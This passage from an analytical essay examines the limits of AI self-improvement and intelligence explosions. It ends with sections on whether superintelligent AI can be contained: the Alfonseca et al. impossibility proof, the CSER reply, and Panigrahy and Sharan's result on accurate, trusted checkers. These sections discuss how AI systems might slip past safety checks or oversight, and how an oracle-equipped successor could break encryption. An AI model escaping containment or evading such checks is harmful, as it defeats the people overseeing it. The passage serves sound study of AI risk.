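A self-improving program with plenty of time could still be limited by a lack of information. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney considered a sequence of programs in which each prints a better successor, with no outside input. Yampolskiy reports that Mahoney proved the Kolmogorov complexity of the nth program grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

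Anyone with the first program and the number n can reconstruct the nth program by running the sequence. The nth program therefore has a description only about log₂ n bits longer than the first program, plus a small overhead, so a million rewrites add about 20 bits.

The same reasoning works if we count steps instead of rewrites. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second for the age of the universe would take about 4 × 10³⁵ steps. Writing that number down takes only 119 bits, so the program would gain at most about 15 characters' worth of information.

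Legg proved that a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n, which limits general prediction. A closed program that starts with a million bits would therefore need at least about 2 to the power of a million steps, more than any computer could ever run, to become a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to two million bits.

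But a program can become much more useful without becoming more complex in this sense. A program that starts with the rules of Go and plays against itself can become stronger than any person. Its finished network may fill a large file, but the rules, the training code, the random numbers and the number of steps are enough to reproduce it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's search also found much better coding agents, and it gained no information from outside the starting system if we count its language model, benchmark and random numbers as part of that system.

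Yampolskiy argues informally that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent must already be as capable as its product. This is true only if capability is measured without regard to time. The Go program could in principle work out its later moves from the start, but it would run out of time and lose every game.

Mahoney's limit does not apply to Chaitin's evolving programs because they receive information from an outside oracle. Each time the oracle accepts or rejects a mutation, it supplies up to one bit that the evolving program could not have computed. After N well-chosen mutations, the evolving program contains about N bits of information about which programs halt. A physical experiment also brings in outside information, but it does not provide answers to non-computable questions.

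### Better data or better thinking?

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that self-modification alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion because it cannot improve prediction enough. He was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described the speed of self-improvement as optimisation power (the effort put into improving a system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve).

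If optimisation power grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and growth is only linear. This could happen if a system makes the easy discoveries first and then has to search longer for each new one. Benthall therefore tries to find out how recalcitrant prediction is.

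He models prediction as Bayesian inference, in which a predictor starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and updates it in the light of data. For example, suppose a burst pipe has a prior probability of 1%, and a wet floor is ten times as likely if the pipe has burst. Seeing a wet floor raises the probability to about 9%. There are four ways to improve such predictions:

- **Accuracy.** The system can calculate the update more exactly, but it can't do better than a perfect calculation.
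- **Speed.** It can find faster algorithms until it reaches the limits of its hardware.
- **Prior.** It can start with better assumptions, but Benthall argues that it has no intelligent way to choose them except by learning from data.
- **Data.** It can collect more informative observations. Benthall sets no limit here, but this requires interaction with the world.

He concludes that a system would mainly need better data and faster hardware, and that people worried about AI should pay more attention to access to data.

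The first two limits exist, but Benthall does not establish that current systems are near them. With 300 possible causes, each present or absent, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so an exact update can require far too much computation. A better approximation could greatly improve predictions from the same data. A system could also test different starting assumptions on its old data and keep those that worked best. Self-modification may therefore bring large gains before data becomes the main obstacle.

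Some kinds of self-modification quickly stop producing gains. Yampolskiy describes a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster. Applied to its own code, it might gain 20% in speed the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. But the program repeats one kind of improvement, and a system that can invent new kinds need not stop at the same point.

### Experiments and new hardware

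A system that chooses its own experiments can learn much more from each observation. Suppose a cable has a break in one of 1,024 sections. Checking sections one by one takes about 500 tests on average. Testing whether a signal reaches the middle rules out half the sections, and repeating this on the remaining sections finds the break in 10 tests. A yes-or-no test supplies at most one bit, so no amount of intelligence would reduce the number of tests below 10 in general.

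If each test took a year, those 10 tests would take 10 years, because each result determines the next test. Sensors at all 1,023 joints would find the break in one year but cost much more. A more intelligent system can plan better experiments and build more equipment, but thinking faster can't speed up some processes, such as the growth of a tree or the ageing of a patient. Where an accurate simulation exists, computation can replace the wait.

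New hardware raises Benthall's limit on speed, but how much this helps depends on the task. A thousandfold speed-up lets an exhaustive search cover only 10 more bits. If a task's running time grows as n², the same speed-up allows inputs about 32 times as large. Yampolskiy cites Hall's suggestion that an AI might do better to earn money and buy improved hardware or software than to improve itself, because improving itself would mean competing with specialists such as Intel.

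*Complexity no Bar to AI* recounts a simple model that the writer Ramez Naam used to argue that self-improvement would slow down. In the model, a designer of intelligence 1 can build a system of intelligence 2, and the difficulty of building a system grows as the square of its intelligence. If each generation has the same time and hardware, the intelligence levels are 1, 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 and so on, never passing 4.

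The essay objects that Naam holds resources fixed. If each generation also has twice the computing power of the one before, the same model gives levels of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Continued growth therefore depends on whether the system can keep obtaining more hardware. The doubling would eventually have to end, because physical laws limit how much any computer can do. But the model assumes both the difficulty of design and the scale of intelligence, so it cannot predict how capable a system would be at that point.

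## What the limits mean for the usefulness and risk of reachable superintelligence

If some better AI designs are out of reach of every search, it may seem that the AI people can actually build will be less useful and less dangerous than many forecasts suggest. The argument has four steps:

1. For any AI that an affordable search could produce, there is a better design that no affordable search would produce.
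2. Reachable AI therefore falls short of what is possible.
3. The further an AI falls short of what is possible, the less good or harm it can do.
4. Therefore, reachable AI will do less good and less harm than people expect.

The first step is true for some scores but not for others, since a score out of 100 may have a best design that a search can find. The third step is a bigger problem, because it compares AI with the best possible design instead of with people. In these three imaginary cases, doctors, a reachable AI and the best possible design each diagnose the same 1,000 patients:

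| Case | Doctors right | AI right | Best design right | AI's lead over doctors | AI's shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 950 | 960 | 150 | 10 |
| B | 800 | 950 | 999 | 150 | 49 |
| C | 800 | 810 | 820 | 10 | 10 |

The benefit of using the AI depends on its lead over people. In both case A and case B, using it gives 150 more patients the right diagnosis, even though the AI falls much further short of the best design in B. In cases A and C it falls equally short, but it helps 15 times as many extra patients in A.

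The same is true of harm when an AI and people are in conflict. *Complexity no Bar to AI* compares the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at about 2882, with Komodo, a program rated 3358 in 2016. By the standard formula, Komodo would score about 94% of the points against Carlsen. If we ignore draws, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Komodo has this advantage even though its play is imperfect, as later, stronger programs show.

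An AI can also do harm without being more intelligent than people. A faulty controller can wreck a power station even though its operators are far more intelligent. Access matters too, since a highly intelligent system may do no harm if it can't reach anything dangerous. But faults and access don't depend on designs that nobody can build either.

A weaker version of the argument is sound. Self-improvement could stop far below the limits of intelligence itself, so any hope or fear that relies on an AI reasoning perfectly is doubtful. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that people sometimes assume self-improvement would stop only at those limits, and so treat the resulting AI as omniscient or perfectly rational. But an AI can be far from perfect and still far ahead of people.

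### Small leads and large effects

*Complexity no Bar to AI* rejects another argument, that AI will overtake people but its lead will have little effect. According to this argument, most important tasks are computationally hard, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. The rewards would be only slightly greater and add up to little over time, so AIs would change little, individually or together.

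The essay challenges every step. Better code and specialised chips can make one system thousands of times as fast as another that faces the same steep rise in difficulty. In a competitive market, a small lead can bring a large reward. A delivery company with a profit margin of a few per cent gains a major advantage by cutting the last 1–2% of waste from its routes. Small leads can also compound. An investor who earns 6% a year instead of 5% has about 60% more after 50 years. Developers can also copy an AI onto as many computers as they can afford, whereas every human expert needs years of training.

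Brains are an example of diminishing returns with large effects. A person has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 113 times a cat's 760 million. Each extra neuron may have added less than the one before, but together they let people remake the planet.

These examples show that a small lead can have a large effect, but not that it always does. A slightly better chess player can win nearly every match, while a slightly better weather forecast may be only slightly more useful. The computational difficulty of a task doesn't determine how much a small lead matters.

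### What a reachable superintelligence could not do

No program can answer every halting question or compute every Busy Beaver number, however intelligent it is. Ord lists limits that would apply even to a perfect reasoner. Such a reasoner would still need experiments to learn about the world, might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents, and could lose an unbalanced game. For example, the best possible chess player with only a king left would lose to anyone who knows how to win with a king and queen.

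People face all these limits too, so the limits give them no advantage over AI. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the technologist Nathan Myhrvold, who overlooks this when he argues that people who work on computationally hard problems need never worry about running out of work. Chess and Go are hard in the same sense, but programs play both better than any person.

On some tasks, no AI could do better than people already do. Tic-tac-toe, an example from Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), has an optimal strategy, so a child who has learned it will at least draw against any superintelligence.

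An AI could have a large lead on the many tasks that people can do only slowly or badly, even though people can in principle carry out any program that a computer can. If a computer performs 10¹⁵ operations in a second, someone working through them with pencil and paper, at one per second, would need about 32 million years.

People would keep an advantage where they had information or access that the AI lacked. For example, someone who has chosen a secret random number can state it, while an AI could only guess. This advantage doesn't depend on computability, and it disappears once the AI learns the number.

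Gaps in AI training could give people a more lasting advantage. Ord notes that training data leaves out much of what people know but cannot easily put into words, and that much recent progress has come from tasks whose answers a program can check. If progress stalls on other tasks, even an AI with unlimited computing power could be worse than people at some of them. These gaps depend on how developers train AI, and no theorem rules out closing them.

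### A ceiling and its height

Hutter considers whether a maximum level of intelligence would rule out an intelligence explosion, as it might seem to. He uses a measure that averages how well an agent achieves its goals across all environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and the highest belongs to AIXI, the ideal agent that no program can match exactly.

How far an AI could surpass people depends on how far people are below the ceiling. If the maximum score is 1 and people scored 0.9, an AI could score at most about 11% more. If they scored 0.001, it could score almost 1,000 times as much. Hutter doubts that people are near the top but can't rule it out. People are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more than worms, and he sees no good argument that the series must end close to us. He also says that even a tiny lead near the top might decide which of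 two agents survives, as a split second can decide a race.

Even if people were near the upper limit of intelligence, an AI could still think much faster than they do. Hutter distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion. If a simulated world and everyone in it speed up equally, the inhabitants notice no change and become no more intelligent, but people outside would see a great difference. Hutter suggests that people near the limit could record the faster minds and follow them in slow motion, though a recording would be of little use to someone who has to respond in time.

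A ceiling may also have little effect on growth until a system gets close to it. Ord illustrates this with a standard equation for growth that levels off:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K.

If capability follows a logistic curve, the ceiling barely slows growth while capability is far below it. Suppose capability at first doubles every year and the ceiling is a million times the starting level. For the first 13 years, the percentage growth rate stays within 1% of what it would be without a ceiling. Capability reaches half the ceiling after about 20 years. Real progress may not follow this curve, and improvements may become harder to find long before the ceiling.

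The time needed to produce each new generation is a different kind of limit. Ord describes a model by Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers double the speed of computers, and therefore their own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If no generation can take less than a month, speed doubles five times in just under four years and then once a month. It never becomes infinite, but it still rises about 4,000-fold in the following year.

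Other limits could stop the process early. Ord mentions those of silicon chips, neural networks, the available training data and the first AI in the series. An explosion would end at the lowest limit it couldn't get past, so two explosions that began with different systems might end at different levels.

Yampolskiy proposes instead that all self-improving systems aiming at superintelligence would converge on the same software, a practical approximation of AIXI. He argues that if intelligence has a maximum, many systems will eventually reach it by different routes. They will then shorten their code to run faster, until they find the smallest program with that level of ability. He acknowledges that the argument would fail if intelligence had no maximum, if several programs tied for the shortest, or if the systems were specialised for different environments.

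The claim is doubtful even if intelligence has a maximum. The shortest program is often not the fastest. A short program can play perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end, but it would take far too long to choose a move. Also, no program can find the shortest equivalent of every program it receives, since that would solve the halting problem. Yampolskiy also infers that convergence would put a single decision-maker in control of everything. But systems with the same software could still have opposing goals, as two copies of a chess program do when they play each other.

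Yampolskiy's conclusion about how high the ceiling is is more plausible. He expects physical limits to stop self-improvement eventually, but thinks we are probably so far below them that the result would still seem superintelligent to us. *Complexity no Bar to AI* similarly points out that a runaway train doesn't have to reach the speed of light to escape its driver's control. The essay goes too far in asserting that improvement will end above human level. One of Ord's early limits could stop it before then, although programs have already passed human level in chess and Go.

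Good's original argument did not require endless growth either. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel note in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* that it was more about how an explosion would begin than how far it would go.

### Capability without a guarantee

Some limits on search could make reachable AI more dangerous. A search can select a design because it does well on tests, although no general gate can certify every improvement. This suggests a second argument:

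1. Tests are often enough to establish that a design is more capable.
2. Tests are not enough to guarantee that it will never cause serious harm.
3. No general method can supply that guarantee.
4. Therefore, developers may have a highly capable AI before they can guarantee that it is safe.

The first two steps are sound. An AI that proves 900 new theorems is clearly good at proving theorems, whatever it does in other cases, but an AI that does no harm in 1,000 tests may still be harmful. If it caused harm in 0.3% of cases, it would have about a 5% chance of passing every test, and it would cause harm about 3,000 times in a million uses.

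*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) supports the third step with a proof. It defines a superintelligent machine as one that runs a program R on an input D describing the state of the world, and then acts on the result. R must be able to simulate any Turing machine. To contain the machine, a control program has to block R whenever running it on D would harm people, and allow it otherwise.

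The proof resembles that of Rice's theorem. A program can run a Turing machine T in isolation and then carry out a harmful action if T halts. This program causes harm exactly when T halts, so a checker that could always tell whether a program causes harm would solve the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore conclude that containment is impossible to compute.

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment so that the control program must allow everything harmless. A control program that blocks everything would prevent harm but make the AI useless. Their theorem therefore rules out combining perfect safety with full use of every harmless program, but it doesn't establish how much use developers would have to give up. They also accept that an approximate checker's error rate might be arbitrarily small, though not zero.

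In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk point out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas developers need to know about a particular program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. Engineers have proved much larger programs correct, including an operating system. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

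Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argue that such proofs work only for restricted programs, such as train schedulers, and that an AI able to help with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in this way. They also consider a superintelligent machine harder to assess than a Busy Beaver candidate because it would be far more complex. But size alone doesn't make a program hard to assess. A million-state machine that moves one step right in each state and then halts is easy to understand, while the six-state Antihydra is not.

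CSER answers that developers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs, and that the AI would have little reason to run them anyway. This is a good answer in principle, but in practice it would make a coding agent less useful, since such an agent is useful partly because it can write and run new programs. Developers can limit how long these programs run and what they can affect, but they then have to show that the limits work. CSER accepts that complex AI may be unpredictable in practice, and considers this a great potential source of risk.

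The reply is also less reassuring for designs found by a search. Engineers can write a program so that its safety is easy to prove, but a search that rewards only capability does not select for such programs. Developers could reward designs that are easy to check, or reject all others, though this might exclude the most capable ones. The second argument is therefore a good reason to expect capable designs to arrive before proofs that they are safe, unless developers make checking part of the search.

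A system without a safety guarantee isn't necessarily dangerous. Suppose tests catch 90% of harmful designs and pass every harmless one. If 1% of the tested designs are harmful, about 0.1% of those that pass will be harmful. If half are harmful, about 9% of those that pass will be. The theorems don't determine how common harmful designs are, so we can't use them to calculate the risk.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

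A developer might settle for a checker that never makes a mistake but sometimes answers "don't know". In a paper for the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that such a system must miss some answers that people can prove. They define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer.
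- A group of people trust a system if they all assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all three. Let A be an accurate AI that judges whether programs halt on every input. We can write a program G that takes a program P and a text T and checks whether T is a genuine record of A concluding that P always halts. If it isn't, G stops. If it is, G runs P on the pair (P, T) and outputs something different from P's answer.

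G always halts, because it runs P only when A has correctly concluded that P always halts. But A can never reach this conclusion about G. If it did, someone could give G its own code and the record of A's conclusion. G would have to run itself on that same pair and output something different from its own answer. G would never finish, so A would have been wrong. People who trust A can therefore prove in a few lines that G always halts, but A cannot reach that conclusion.

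The problem remains even with a time limit. For any step limit, such as a billion, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that does not halt within it. People who trust the AI have a short proof of this, but the AI needs almost that many steps to give the answer. Similar results hold for checking whether a program ever enters a harmful state, if the AI always halts and never enters such a state itself. They also hold for some systems that only estimate probabilities.

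A second program that also assumed A to be accurate could prove the fact about G as easily as a person could, so this task does not give people a permanent advantage over AI. The same reply applies to the Lucas–Penrose argument. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they are not arguing that human reasoning is generally superior, and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

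Their definition of human-level reasoning is also very strict, because a system fails if it misses a single problem that any person can provably solve. By that standard, a mathematician who could not prove one theorem that a colleague had proved would fail. The result does not rule out an AI that is far better than people at nearly everything.

The theorem means that a safety checker that is never wrong must sometimes answer "don't know". Developers can block every program that gets this answer, but they would lose some harmless ones, and commercial pressure might tempt them to run blocked programs anyway.

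### The risk from a non-computable successor

A successor with a halting oracle could be dangerous in new ways. For example, it could find the 256-bit key to an encrypted message, as long as it could recognise the right key when it tried it. It would write a program that searches all the keys beginning with 0, halts if one works and otherwise runs forever. The oracle's answer about whether this program halts would reveal the first bit. Repeating this for each bit would take 256 questions, or less than 11 days with the box in Dai's story, which answers one question an hour. An ordinary program could also find the key by trying every possibility, but that might take 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

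An oracle could also make ordinary AI safer. Under the assumptions that Alfonseca and colleagues use, people could write a program that simulates an AI and halts at the first harmful action. The oracle could then determine whether the program would ever halt, and so whether the AI would ever do harm. It could not do this for every AI that also used the oracle, so some of those AIs could still escape the check.

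Whether this risk is real depends on physics, because no change to a program's code can give it a halting oracle. Hutter notes that modern physics raises severe barriers to building one.

A reachable superintelligence might be better than people at finding a way past these barriers, if one exists. Even then, a device that gets past them might be of little use as a weapon. In Etesi and Németi's proposal, only a traveller who falls into a black hole learns the device's answers, and the traveller can never send them back.
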